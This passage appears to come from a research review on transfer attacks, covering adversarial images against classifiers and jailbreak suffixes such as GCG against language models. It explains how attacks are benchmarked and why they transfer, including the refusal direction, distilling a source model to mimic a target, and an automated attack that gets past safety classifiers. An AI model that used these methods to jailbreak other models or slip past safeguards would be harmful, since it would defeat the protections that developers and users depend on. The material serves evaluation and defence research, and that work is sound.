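Li and colleagues had a stake in some of the results, since ILA++ is their own method, but they also report their methods' failures. The stronger attack on EfficientNetV2 became weaker when they added linear backpropagation, which members of the group invented. The targets' average accuracy rose from 53.0% to 90.1%.

A baseline can also be weak because researchers gave it less information than the new attack. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) surveyed 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers in *SoK* and sorted them by what the attacker knows. They found that some papers compared a new attack with older ones designed for an attacker who knows less. One such attack, ODS-RGF, sends queries to the target and uses four source models to decide which changes to try. The paper that introduced it compared it with the Square Attack, a random search that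 uses no source models. Suya and colleagues gave the Square Attack the same four models in the simplest way they could, by first trying adversarial images made on those models and then sending queries only for the images that failed.

| Attack | Success rate (%) | Average number of queries |
|---|---|---|
| Square Attack, no source models | 100 | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF, four source models | 97.7 | 1,242 |
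| Square Attack, four source models | 100 | 117 |

ODS-RGF needs about half as many queries as the original baseline, but more than ten times as many as the improved baseline. Its advantage over the original baseline came from access to the source models, which the older attack could use more effectively.

Wang and colleagues make similar complaints in their 2026 review. They point out that several later attacks that modify the update rule do worse than variance tuning. AI-FGTM, which replaces momentum with a more elaborate optimiser, averaged 36.3% in their benchmark, compared with 52.7% for variance tuning. That comparison is uneven, because variance tuning computes 21 gradients per round and AI-FGTM only one. But AI-FGTM also does worse than ordinary momentum, which averaged 38.3% with one gradient per round.

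Among the input transformations, Wang and colleagues single out a method that averages gradients over several differently resized copies of the image and reaches 68.1%. Some later methods also use several copies but do not match it, and Wang and colleagues blame this on papers leaving out closely related baselines. They also object to papers that compare a new input transformation with attacks that modify the update rule. Input transformations often transfer better as a class, so a new one can beat those attacks without improving on other input transformations.

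### Unequal computation

A module that computes many gradients per round needs a baseline that computes just as many. Li and colleagues built such baselines for three attacks, including variance tuning. The baseline for variance tuning averages the gradients of noisy copies, with the same number of backward passes. All three baselines did better than the original attacks. The researchers conclude that the attacks' gains probably come mostly from averaging, not from the mechanisms that the original papers proposed.

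The same rule can put a module at a disadvantage. When Li and colleagues searched for a strong combination, they limited every input transformation to one altered copy per round. Adding scaling to the best combination then lowered its success by 0.7 points, and adding Admix lowered it by 1.7. Admix normally averages 15 gradients per round, so they tested a reduced version of it. They suspect that so many alterations at once leave an image unlike anything the source model has learned. They also did not retune the settings for each combination.

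A round of one attack can also take much longer than a round of another, so comparing attacks at equal rounds can give one of them far more computation. Suya and colleagues ran targeted attacks on a DenseNet-201, first for 100 rounds each and then for 30 minutes per batch of images. Momentum with resizing came slightly behind a rival called SMI-FGSM at 100 rounds, but ahead of it at 30 minutes, because it could run about twice as many rounds in that time. Its success rate was under 20% at 40 rounds, the customary limit for targeted attacks, but rose to nearly 80% when it ran for long enough, which still took less time than 40 rounds of Admix.

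They recommend running each attack until its success rate levels off, or giving all attacks the same running time when time is limited. Running time depends on the hardware and the quality of the code. Ben-Tov and Sharif avoided this by capping arithmetic operations, but that cap doesn't account for how efficiently a method uses the hardware. Reporting results under both limits would let readers see whether the ranking of attacks depends on the limit.

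More rounds do not always help, and results on the source model are of little use in deciding when to stop. Suya and colleagues found that success on the source models reached 100% almost immediately, while success on the target was still low and rising. With an adversarially trained target, success peaked after about ten rounds even though the loss on the source models kept increasing. An attacker without access to the target can't see that peak, so reporting success at the target's best round assumes information the attacker would not have.

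### Targets that are too familiar

Transfer is easier between similar networks, so testing on a narrow set of targets can rank attacks misleadingly. In TA-Bench, Li and colleagues compared their strong combination of modules with GAPF, a trained generator, using ResNet-152 as the source model for both. The generator did slightly better on VGG-19, another convolutional network, with a success rate of 93.8% compared with 92.9% for the combination. On the vision transformer ViT-B, the generator's success rate was only 14.2%, while the combination's was 50.5%.

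Shared training data can also make attacks seem to transfer better than they would against a real target. The benchmark's source and target models were all trained on the same large image collection, ImageNet, a setting that Suya and colleagues describe as the most explored in the literature. A company's model may be trained on private data with different labels. Suya and colleagues cite earlier work in which success dropped considerably when the source and target did not share training data. They also note that hardly anyone has studied attackers who have plenty of data that only partly resembles the target's.

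A deployed classifier resizes and crops an image before classifying it, but many papers skip this step. When Li and colleagues restored it, the average success rate of I-FGSM attacks crafted on a ResNet-50 fell from 13.8% to 12.2%, a relative drop of about 12%.

Researchers who tune a module on the same targets they report will overstate its gain, even if the module does nothing. Suppose they try 20 useless settings on 100 inputs, and each has a true success rate of 30%. Each measured rate has a standard error of 4.6 points, so if the errors are independent, the best of the 20 will average about 38.6%. The researchers would report a gain of more than eight points that would disappear on new inputs.

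Li and colleagues tuned the settings on 500 images kept separate from the test images, but they used the same networks that served as targets in the main comparison. Because the settings could therefore have been fitted to those networks, they repeated the test on 15 others. The conclusions held, except that a different attack had the single best result.

Targets that are too easy can hide differences between attacks. According to Suya and colleagues, almost every attack reaches nearly 100% success on standard models when the perturbation budget is large enough. With the budget halved, success could fall below 60%, and the attacks were easier to tell apart.

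### Averages and relative gains

An average over targets should leave out the source model, on which nearly every iterative attack succeeds. In the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, I-FGSM's average success rate is 27.7% over all thirteen models but 21.7% without the source. The one-step attack's average drops much less, from 30.3% to 28.7%, because it often fails on the source too. Leaving out the source widens the one-step attack's lead from 2.6 to 7.0 points.

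Including the source model in the average also makes gains look smaller. Momentum raises the average by 10.6 points over all thirteen models and by 11.5 points when the source is excluded. Neither average shows how much the gain varies between targets.

Relative gains mislead most when the base attack almost never works. On 100 inputs, an attack whose success rate doubles from 1% to 2% has succeeded only one more time. Reporting both success rates and the number of inputs prevents this misunderstanding.

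### When jailbreak success rates can be compared

Attack success rates depend on more choices for language models than for classifiers, and papers often leave some of these choices unstated. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published comparisons therefore don't support the conclusions researchers draw from them. They treat a success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, and a comparison as a claim about two such probabilities. Three things define the probability: what counts as a success, which requests the attacker might make, and the conditions of the attack, such as the attacker's access to the model.

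A comparison of two attack success rates has to meet two conditions. Conceptual coherence means that the probabilities they estimate are of the same kind, so comparing them makes sense. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a medical trial that compares survival after two years on a new drug with survival after three years on the old one. Adding more patients would not make that comparison meaningful. Measurement validity means that each success rate accurately estimates its probability. Confidence intervals don't help with either condition, because they cover only the chance variation between samples.

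The choice of requests can also make comparisons misleading. Studies often report that a model is more vulnerable in one category of harm than in another without matching the categories for difficulty. If the questions about adult content were mild and those about violence were extreme, the difference in attack success would reflect the choice of questions rather than the model's vulnerability, unless the questions represented what people actually ask in each category.

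Some requests in these collections are not harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 requests that Chu and colleagues had written to compare 17 jailbreaks on eight models. Even without an attack, the models' responses to 31% to 52% of the requests counted as successful jailbreaks. One request was about how subscriptions to adult websites work. Of the ten requests about political activities, only one would clearly have led the model to breach OpenAI's usage policy if it had complied. Seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. Chu and colleagues had described the high success rate in this category as surprising, given OpenAI's ban.

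Requests that a model answers even without an attack also distort measured gains. If a third of the requests are like this, a module has almost no room to improve on them, and the average gain will understate how much the module helps on the rest. An attack that confuses the model may even stop it from answering some of these requests, which makes the module appear to do harm.

### Repeated tries

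Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can fail once and succeed the next time. If each try succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $K$ tries is

$$1 - (1-p)^K$$

With $p = 1\%$, this is about 40% for 50 tries and 98% for 392 tries.

In 2023, Yangsibo Huang and colleagues reported that their attack, which varies the model's sampling settings, succeeded on 89% of requests to Llama 2 13B Chat, compared with 31% for GCG. Their attack drew eight answers under each of 49 settings and kept the one that a scoring model rated highest. They ran GCG for 500 rounds but drew only one answer, using the final suffix. Chouldechova and colleagues object that a success rate based on the best of 392 answers measures something different from one based on a single answer. They suggest also testing 392 of the suffixes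 that GCG produces during its run.

A repeat of the experiment tested whether the settings themselves made the model more vulnerable. The success rate stayed near 20% under most settings when the model gave one answer per request, but the rate for the best of 49 answers rose as the sampling became more random. This happened because randomness spreads the chances of success more evenly over the requests. If a model always answers 20% of requests and never answers the rest, its success rate is 20% after either one try or fifty. If it instead answers every request with a probability of 20%, the rate is 20% after one try but almost 100% after fifty. A module that only makes the answers more varied can therefore show a large gain when the best of many tries is counted, but no gain when each request is tried once.

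Chouldechova and colleagues also sent each of Chu's 160 requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times, without any jailbreak and with very random sampling. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. The best jailbreak in Chu's study had reached 88% with about 50 tries, and most of the others stayed below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the result shows that a jailbreak given many tries should be compared with a baseline given equally many. For that baseline, the researchers recommend plain resampling or, as a stronger alternative, the random alterations of *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*.

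The 83% figure is not the share of harmful requests that the model answered harmfully, because some of the requests were harmless and a judge's mistakes accumulate over repeated tries. If a judge wrongly accepts 1% of failed answers, about 40% of the requests that the model never truly answers will count as successes after 50 tries.

### Errors by automated judges

Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate, $t$ the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and $f$ the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. For a single try per request, the expected measured rate is

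$$S = t\,\alpha + f\,(1 - \alpha)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues show how a judge's errors can make two equally vulnerable models appear different. In their example, half the attacks on each model succeed, and the judge labels 80% of answers correctly for each, yet the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. The judge must therefore recognise 76% of successes and mislabel 16% of failures as successes for the first model, compared with 90% and 30% for the second. Reporting the judge's overall accuracy would not reveal this difference.

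The formula implies that if the judge's error rates are the same with and without the module, the measured gain is the true gain multiplied by $t - f$. With $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.3$, a true gain of 20 points shrinks to 12. But a module can also change the error rates by changing the kind of answers the model gives. Suppose the true success rate is 10% with and without the module and $t$ stays at 0.9, but the module produces more answers that sound compliant and contain nothing useful, which raises $f$ from 0.1 to 0.3. The measured success rate then doubles from 18% to 36%.

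There is evidence that errors vary in this way. Chouldechova and colleagues cite Mei and colleagues, who found that common judges count some invented, meaningless answers as successes. They suspect that garbled suffixes like those GCG produces cause more such answers than attacks in ordinary language do. They also cite a study by Andriushchenko and colleagues in which the choice of judge reversed the ranking of two models. A rule-based judge gave a success rate of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a language-model judge gave 64% and 36%.

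Researchers can correct for these errors if they label a sample of answers by hand for each target and each attack. Solving the formula for the true rate gives

$$\alpha = \frac{S - f}{t - f}$$

In the example above, the correction returns both measured rates to 50%. It becomes unreliable when $t$ and $f$ are close, because dividing by their small difference magnifies every uncertainty in the sample. It also requires a clear definition of success, and Chouldechova and colleagues complain that few studies provide one.

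### Whether a counted success is a useful answer

A model may comply with a request and still give a poor answer, because the jailbreak has made the task harder to understand or carry out. A judge can't easily check whether harmful instructions would work. Researchers therefore measure the loss in quality by comparing the model's accuracy with and without the jailbreak on questions with known answers.

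*The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić and colleagues, 2025) defines this loss as the relative drop in the jailbroken model's performance compared with the same model without safety tuning. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) summarises its results for eight attacks on versions of Llama 3.1 and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, tested with mathematics and biology questions. The loss was close to zero for attacks that fine-tune the model or fill the prompt with many examples, and over 90% for some attacks in which another language model rewrites the request. Two attacks with the same success rate could therefore differ greatly in how useful they are to an attacker.

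Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic, a different group from the inventors of AdvPrefix, asked whether the loss persists in more capable models. They tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models with five sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly about biology. Many of the jailbreaks came from outside experts who had attacked Anthropic's safeguards. For each jailbreak and set of questions, they tried ten ways of asking for the answer and kept the best score, as a determined attacker would.

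| Model | Mean relative loss (%) | Mean absolute loss (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 33.1 | 20.4 |
| Opus 4.6, maximum thinking effort | 7.7 | 7.1 |

The loss falls by a factor of more than four in relative terms but by a factor of just under three in points, so here too the choice of measure affects the conclusion. The loss falls partly because 19 of the 28 jailbreaks encode the request in a cipher, and Opus 4.5 could read some ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not.

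The loss also depended on the task and the jailbreak. Averaged over the models, it was 21.8% on the questions requiring the most reasoning and 12.0% on those that mainly tested recall. Jailbreaks that added more text to the request tended to cause larger losses (rank correlation 0.69), though suffixes from GCG caused almost none on any model. A module that only improves the search for a short suffix may therefore preserve answer quality, while one that encodes or wraps the request could raise the success rate but make the answers worse. The study did not test this directly, because it did not compare attacks with and without modules.

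An average over 28 jailbreaks is a poor guide to what an attacker can achieve by choosing the best one. One automated attack, which searches for text to put in front of the request, reduced Opus 4.6's performance by only 2% at maximum thinking effort. On the three models that Anthropic protects with separate classifiers, it got past the classifier in 92% to 100% of cases. These rates come from only 25 harmful requests, so the 95% confidence interval around the lowest runs from about 74% to 99%. Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers should not count on jailbreaks to make a model less capable.

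Their evidence for this is strongest for short biology questions. They tested a single family of models and assume that performance losses on harmless questions match those on harmful ones. Most of the other jailbreaks in the set do not defeat the current classifiers. In a preliminary test on an agentic task, some of the jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 trained without refusals by 40% on average. Losses that are small on multiple-choice questions may therefore be larger on longer tasks.

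## Why an attack made on one model works on another

A module that improves transfer has to change the adversarial input in a way that affects the target model, even though the attacker never queries that model. Some researchers explain transfer by what different models have in common, such as features, gradients or internal representations, while others focus on how attacks fail to transfer when they fit their source model too closely. Both explanations can be true, but they lead to different expectations about which modules should help and on which targets.

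### Shared features and aligned gradients

*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) reviews explanations of transfer first proposed for image classifiers. Ilyas and colleagues (2019) found that different models tend to learn similar non-robust features, which leaves them open to the same attacks. A non-robust feature is a pattern that helps a classifier predict the label but that a tiny change to the image can remove or reverse. A faint texture common in photographs of dogs might be one. If two networks rely on that texture, an attacker who erases it to fool the first will often fool the second.

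If this is right, a module helps by steering the perturbation towards features that many networks use, and it should help less on a target that learned different ones. The benchmark by Wang and colleagues fits this, since momentum helped far more against VGG-16 than against the adversarially trained model. Suya and colleagues also cite a drop in success when the source and target have different training data, which fits too. However, almost any explanation predicts weaker transfer to an unusual target, so neither result favours shared features over the alternatives.

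Demontis and colleagues (2019) argue that transfer also depends on how similar the models' gradients are and on how complex the models are. A small perturbation raises the target's loss by roughly the sum of each pixel's change times the target's gradient at that pixel. Suppose the target's gradient for three pixels is (3, −1, 2). An attacker who knew this would raise the first and third pixels and lower the second, and the loss would rise by 6 per unit of change. If the attacker relies on a source model whose gradient has the wrong sign for the second pixel, the loss rises by 3 − 1 + 2 = 4. If the wrong sign is on the first pixel instead, the rise is −3 + 1 + 2 = 0.

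By this reasoning, a module is useful when it brings the attacker's steps closer to the target's gradient, regardless of its effect on the source's loss. That could explain why a module can help on one target and hurt on another. For example, the translation module blurs the gradient, which may bring it closer to DiffPure's gradient and further from Swin's. The source's complexity plausibly matters because a more complex network can have a more irregular loss surface, where the gradient at any one point is a poor guide to another network's gradient. Modules that average over neighbouring images should then help most with such sources. But networks that share features will usually have similar gradients too, so a correlation between gradient similarity and transfer would be consistent with both explanations.

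### Overfitting and interactions within the perturbation

Dong and colleagues' overfitting explanation concerns only the source model. If it is right, extra rounds of optimisation should hurt transfer unless a module keeps the attack from exploiting peculiarities of the source. Their evidence comes from an intervention, in which switching from the one-step attack to I-FGSM reduced transfer. But Suya and colleagues found that an attack with momentum and resizing kept improving on its target long after it had reached 100% success on its sources. Long optimisation is therefore not harmful in itself, and the term "overfitting" does not identify which features an attack learns from its source fail to transfer.

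Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, propose a measurable answer. They divide a perturbation into regions, 16 by 16 in their experiments, and measure how much the regions depend on one another. Let $v(S)$ be the rise in the source model's loss when the attacker applies only the regions in the set $S$. The interaction between regions $a$ and $b$ is the amount by which the presence of one increases the contribution of the other, averaged over sets of the remaining regions:

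$$I_{ab} = \mathbb{E}_{S}\big\{[v(S \cup \{a,b\}) - v(S \cup \{a\})] - [v(S \cup \{b\}) - v(S)]\big\}$$

Suppose a perturbation has two regions, $a$ and $b$. Each raises the loss by 1 alone, and together they raise it by 5, so the interaction is (5 − 1) − (1 − 0) = 3. In a second perturbation, each region raises the loss by 2.5 alone and together they raise it by 5, so the interaction is zero. The two perturbations are equally strong on the source model. But on a target model where $b$ has no effect and $a$ alone has the same effect as on the source, the first perturbation raises the loss by only 1 and the second by 2.5.

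Zhang and colleagues prove that more transferable perturbations tend to have smaller interactions and that many-step attacks generally produce larger interactions than single-step attacks. They explain the connection by noting that networks can rank different wrong labels as second most likely. When regions work together to push an image towards the label ranked second by the source model, this helps little on a target model that ranks a different label second. They also report that interactions involving many regions account for most of an attack's strength on the source but transfer less well than simple ones.

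Their best-known claim is that twelve existing methods all reduce interactions. The twelve include momentum, averaging over noisy copies, linear backpropagation, the Intermediate Level Attack and reverse adversarial perturbation. Resizing, translation and the Skip Gradient Method, three of the most common modules, are not among them. At least two of the twelve aren't modules in the sense used here, because one trains auxiliary models and the other uses an adversarially trained source model.

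Twelve successful methods all reduce interactions, but they may share other properties too, so this is only a correlation. Two interventions provide stronger evidence. Zhang and colleagues added a penalty on interactions to the attack's loss, and report that this improved transfer significantly. They also removed components of existing methods that sometimes worked against the reduction in interactions, and report that this usually improved transfer. But a penalty on interactions could also make the loss flatter around the image or bring the gradient closer to other networks' gradients, and either change might be what improves transfer.

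If many modules work by reducing interactions, their gains should overlap when an attacker combines them. PGN gained little from most additions, which fits this explanation, though a strong attack also has less room to improve. One result is harder to explain. Momentum and the Intermediate Level Attack are both among the twelve methods, yet momentum weakened the intermediate-level step in Huang and colleagues' tests. Either combining the two increases interactions or something else also affects transfer.

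### The refusal direction

For language models, researchers can look for the causes of transfer in the activations, where safety tuning seems to leave an identifiable trace. Arditi and colleagues (2024) found that subtracting one direction from a model's activations reduces refusals of harmful requests, while adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones. This refusal direction $v$ is the average activation for harmful requests minus the average for harmless ones, taken at the layer where the result influences behaviour most.

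Ball and colleagues used this direction to study why some GCG suffixes work on many requests and others on few. They ran GCG on Qwen 2.5 3B, Vicuna 13B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.2 1B, using 100 harmful requests and 100 random seeds per request, which gave 10,000 suffixes per model. They then tried each suffix on the other 99 requests, for a total of 990,000 combinations per model. Another language model judged the answers, and a research assistant who checked 2,000 of them agreed with it 98.65% of the time.

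Three quantities describe each combination of request and suffix. Let $a_i$ be the model's activations at the end of request $i$, and $a_{ij}$ the activations when suffix $j$ follows the request.

- **Refusal connectivity** is $\langle a_i, v\rangle$, the extent to which the bare request activates the refusal direction.
- **Suffix push** is $\langle a_i, v\rangle - \langle a_{ij}, v\rangle$, the amount by which the suffix reduces that activation.
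- **Orthogonal shift** is the length of the part of $a_{ij} - a_i$ at right angles to $v$, or how far the suffix moves the activations in ways unrelated to refusal.

In two dimensions with $v = (1, 0)$, a suffix might move a request's activations from (4, 1) to (1, 3). The connectivity is 4, the push is 3, and the orthogonal shift is 2.

Ball and colleagues fitted logistic regressions to predict whether a combination succeeds, first from each quantity alone and then from all three together with their pairwise products. They accounted for differences in how easy the requests were and how strong the suffixes were. The coefficients below show how much the log-odds of success change when a quantity rises by one standard deviation.

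| Quantity | Qwen 2.5 | Vicuna | Llama 2 | Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal connectivity, alone | 0.31* | −1.54 | 0.08* | 0.07* |
| Suffix push, alone | 2.59 | 2.87 | 3.56 | 1.28 |
| Orthogonal shift, alone | 1.44 | 0.08 | 2.54 | 1.06 |
| Refusal connectivity, jointly | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18* |
| Suffix push, jointly | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 |
| Orthogonal shift, jointly | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 |

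*Not statistically significant.

Suffix push is the most consistent predictor. In the joint regression for Qwen, a typical request and suffix with average values succeed about 2.9% of the time, and increasing the push by one standard deviation raises this to about 39%. On Llama 3.2, the same increase raises the rate only from about 0.14% to 0.41%. The coefficient for orthogonal shift changes sign between models once the regression includes the other quantities, so orthogonal shift is a poor basis for a general explanation.

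The joint coefficients for connectivity and push need careful interpretation because push contains connectivity by definition. If success depended only on how strongly the refusal direction is active after the suffix, which is connectivity minus push, a regression on both would give connectivity a negative coefficient and push a positive one, as in all four columns. Connectivity alone could still predict little if suffixes push the most strongly refused requests furthest. On this reading, success depends on where the suffix leaves the activations, and the starting point matters mainly because it determines how far they have to move.

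A suffix made for one request is not much more likely to work on another just because the two requests have similar meanings. Ball and colleagues found that this similarity explained at most 4.8% of the variation in success, while the three activation quantities and their products explained between 19% and 69%.

All of these results are correlations. A large push might cause the model to comply, or it might be a sign that the model is about to comply for some other reason. Arditi and colleagues' experiments make a causal role plausible, and Ball and colleagues ran two interventions to test it.

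In one test, they had Vicuna rephrase each request ten times and checked whether versions with higher connectivity were harder to jailbreak. The correlations had the expected sign but were very weak, at −0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama 3.2, so connectivity accounts for about 1% and 3% of the variation. Rephrasing a request also changes things other than its connectivity.

In the other, they built the finding into GCG by adding a term to its loss that rewards either push or orthogonal shift. Each term is an add-on module that replaces part of the objective. They tested six weights for each term on Llama 3.2 with 20 requests, trying every suffix on all 20. The best weight for push raised the success rate from 1.38% to 2.14%, and the best weight for orthogonal shift raised it from 1.45% to 2.65%. These are relative improvements of 55% and 83%, but gains of only 0.8 and 1.2 percentage points.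 Some weights lowered the success rate, and the largest weight on orthogonal shift reduced it to 0.1%.

Even these gains are probably somewhat too high, because Ball and colleagues picked the best of six weights using the same data they report. The figures for orthogonal shift also come from only 100 suffixes per weight. Ben-Tov and Sharif got a similar result on a larger model, where a term that moves activations away from the refusal direction raised universality only slightly. GCG may already produce much of the available push when it makes a compliant opening more likely, leaving little for an extra term to add. Both experiments tested suffixes on the same model used to produce them, so they don't show whether more push would help on a different model.

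### Strong sources or weak targets

Ball and colleagues also tested suffixes from Llama 3.2 on Qwen and suffixes from Qwen on Llama 3.2. They found that the Llama suffixes transferred better, and describe this as an asymmetry between a more aligned source and a less aligned target. The regression for transfer from Llama to Qwen resembled Qwen's own, with a coefficient of 1.34 for push. No predictor was significant for transfer from Qwen to Llama, probably because almost no attack succeeded.

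The asymmetry could come entirely from the difference between the targets, since Qwen was the easiest of the four models to jailbreak with its own suffixes and Llama 3.2 was the hardest. It could also arise because a well-defended source yields stronger suffixes. Separating the two explanations requires many sources and many targets.

*AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026) made GCG suffixes for 100 requests on each of 19 models and tried them on the others. Success depended far more on the target model than on the source model. Suffixes from every source succeeded between 60% and 82% of the time on NeuralChat, and none exceeded 1% on Llama 3 8B. Suffixes made on Llama 3 succeeded 1% of the time on Llama 3 itself and 73% of the time on NeuralChat.

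The success rates on NeuralChat depend so little on the source model that they suggest it would answer many of these requests whatever string followed them, which would be a weakness of the target rather than input transfer. Mistral 7B is a more informative target because the source made a clear difference. Suffixes made on Mistral 7B worked on it in 69% of cases, and those made on other models worked in 19% to 38%. A module meant to improve transfer needs to be tested on targets like this one, where success is neither nearly certain nor nearly impossible.

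### Similar representations

If attacks exploit the way a model represents its input, they should transfer best between models that represent inputs alike. Angell, Brinkmann and He tested this in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (2025), using 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families with between 500 million and 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, which gave 10,329 prompts, and drew ten answers to each prompt from every model. A judge scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how harmful and helpful it was. The paper defines a prompt's strength on a model as the average of its ten scores and its success as the highest.

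The measure of similarity between two models uses 10,000 harmless prompts. In each model, every prompt is paired with the 100 others that the model represents most similarly, at a layer four fifths of the way through. The similarity score is the number of pairs found in both models divided by the number found in either. Because the prompts are harmless, two models can't score as similar merely by refusing the same things.

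Angell and colleagues then asked how well a prompt's strength on one model (the source) predicts its success on another (the target). For every pair of models, they measured the probability that a randomly chosen prompt that succeeds on the target was stronger on the source than a randomly chosen prompt that fails. A value of 0.5 means that strength on the source does not help predict success on the target. The values rose with the similarity between the models, and the relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters. Highly similar pairs never had low values, but some dissimilar pairs had high ones, so high similarity appears to be sufficient but not necessary for good prediction.

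The study's 380 pairs include each pair of models twice, once in each direction. Angell and colleagues averaged the two directions and their similarity measure is symmetric, so there are at most 190 different data points, and each model appears in 19 of them. Their transfer measure reflects how well a prompt's strength on the source model predicts its success on the target, not how often attacks succeed. If only 5% of prompts work on the target but they are the strongest on the source, the value is high even though most attacks fail.

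This distinction may explain a result that seems to contradict theirs. Wertheizer and colleagues compared the success rate of GCG suffixes with model similarity, measured by centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the patterns of similarity among prompts inside two models. Within families of related models, more similar pairs had higher transfer, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Across families, the correlation was −0.34, and three other similarity measures also correlated negatively with transfer. The within-family figure excludes Hermes-2 because suffixes made on it transferred well to related models, but suffixes made on those models transferred poorly to it. Including Hermes-2 lowers the correlation to 0.78. Across families, differences in how easily the target models can be attacked may outweigh any effect of similarity.

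Angell and colleagues went beyond correlation by making models more similar. They trained a source model on a target's answers to 52,000 harmless prompts, a process called distillation, and mixed in the source's own refusals so that it would keep refusing harmful requests. Across three pairs of models from different families, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42 in one pair and by 0.10 to 0.12 in the other two. Distillation between models of the same family barely changed their similarity.

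Transfer improved in all three pairs, but the two tests that Angell and colleagues ran support different conclusions. The first measured how well prompts from the fixed collection that were strong on the source worked on the target. Distillation changed neither the prompts nor the target, so the source only became a better predictor of which prompts would work. This helps an attacker choose among existing attacks but doesn't make any of them stronger. In the second test, they used GCG to make new suffixes on the source before and after distillation, and those made afterwards transferred better. This is direct evidence that training a source to imitate a target can produce better attacks on the target.

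The distillation result is weaker evidence that similar representations are the reason attacks transfer. Distillation also teaches the source model the target's style and typical openings, and either could help a suffix transfer. Similarity jumped early in training and then levelled off, but transfer didn't follow the same curve. Angell and colleagues suggest this is because they measured similarity at a single layer.

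If this account is right, add-on modules should produce larger gains when the source and target models are similar, and improving the source model may help more than improving the search for the attack. However, a distilled source model is not an add-on module.

### Overfitting in language models

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks*, attribute failed transfer to overfitting. They measure a token's perceived importance by removing it from the prompt and recording how much the model's prediction of the prompt's intent changes. In their example, a GCG suffix made on Llama 2 7B Chat accounted for 63% of the importance on that model, and the words that carried the harmful intent lost most of theirs. On the larger Llama 2 13B Chat, the suffix accounted for only 35%, and the model refused.

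They conclude that the target turns its attention back to the harmful words, but the example supports only part of this. The suffix clearly lost influence on the target. However, every word of the request gained importance, and the harmful words ended up level with the harmless ones, so the figures don't show that the model singled out the harmful intent.

Swapping the two halves of the suffix reduced its share on the source from 63% to 40%. Such a large drop from a small change suggests that the suffix depends on the exact order of its tokens, so it could easily fail on a model with different weights. Across a full set of requests, Lin and colleagues summed the differences in importance between source and target and got about 12,900 for GCG and 1,900 for their own attack, Perceived-importance Flatten, which makes small changes to the wording of the request instead of adding a long string.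 Summing over tokens favors an attack that adds none, but length can't explain everything, since a third attack adds far more text than GCG and scored lower, at about 9,300.

Their attack also transferred better, getting past GPT-4's refusals on 97.7% of requests, compared with 27.2% for GCG suffixes from Llama 2 7B Chat. The first figure falls to 63.6% when a second check tests whether the answer is actually harmful. The two attacks differ in their objective, in where they change the text and in their source model, so the comparison doesn't isolate overfitting as the cause. Their source model was BERT, an older language model that isn't a safety-tuned chatbot, so a refusal mechanism shared by source and target can hardly explain the attack's success.

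In the study, GCG's own suffixes from Llama 2 7B Chat succeeded on only 1.4% of requests to its larger sibling but on 92.3% to Vicuna 13B. These results don't fit simple versions of either account, since similarity alone would have made the sibling the easier target, and completely overfitted suffixes would have failed on Vicuna too. Vicuna's weaker resistance probably explains most of the difference. The test of success also inflates the rate on Vicuna because it looked only for refusal phrases.

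Lin and colleagues also seem to disagree with Angell and colleagues about how a jailbreak's strength on the source model affects transfer. Angell and colleagues say that stronger jailbreaks are more likely to transfer, whereas Lin and colleagues say that searching for strength on the source ruins transfer. Both can be right because the attacks differ. Angell and colleagues' main test used the same prompts for every model, so a prompt's strength on one model was evidence about the prompt in general. When an attacker optimises a suffix against one model, its strength there is partly a product of the search and reveals less about other models. A module that improves the search could therefore raise success a great deal on the source and very little on other models.

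### A defence as a test

Wertheizer and colleagues tested both ideas on Mistral 7B. They took 15 GCG suffixes from five source models and applied them to 29 requests for which GCG had not optimised them. The suffixes worked in 51.3% of cases. Those with a high final loss, which had done worst at their original task, worked in 71.3%, compared with 46.3% for the rest. The researchers suggest that long optimisation makes a suffix specific to its original request.

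The evidence for this is thin. The three averages imply that only about three of the 15 suffixes were in the high-loss group, and one of those worked on 93.1% of the requests. The suffixes also came from different models and requests, so they differed in more than how far GCG had optimised them. A second experiment varied the number of optimisation rounds directly. Suffixes from ten rounds worked on other requests 30% of the time, and those from 500 rounds worked 36% of the time. More optimisation helped slightly, which is the opposite of what overfitting would cause, but most of the effect was present after ten rounds. Some of that 30% may be requests that Mistral would answer with any string appended.

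Wertheizer and colleagues used the defence, AnchorRep, to test whether similar representations cause transfer. They trained a small add-on to the target's weights so that the target would represent harmful requests differently from a second model, the anchor. Other terms in the training objective pull the representations of harmful requests towards the refusal direction and keep behaviour on harmless requests unchanged. The training used 30 harmful requests and no adversarial examples. Afterwards, the 15 suffixes worked on other requests in only 1.8% of cases.

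That result comes from Mistral alone, and the attack was not adaptive, because it used the same suffixes before and after the defence. A wider test used 2,000 requests with suffixes from 20 source models against five defended models: Mistral, Llama 3 8B, Vicuna 7B, Qwen 1.5 14B and Phi-3 medium. The success rate on Mistral fell from 36.6% to 1.1%. On the other four, it was already below 5% before the defence, so there was little transfer to remove.

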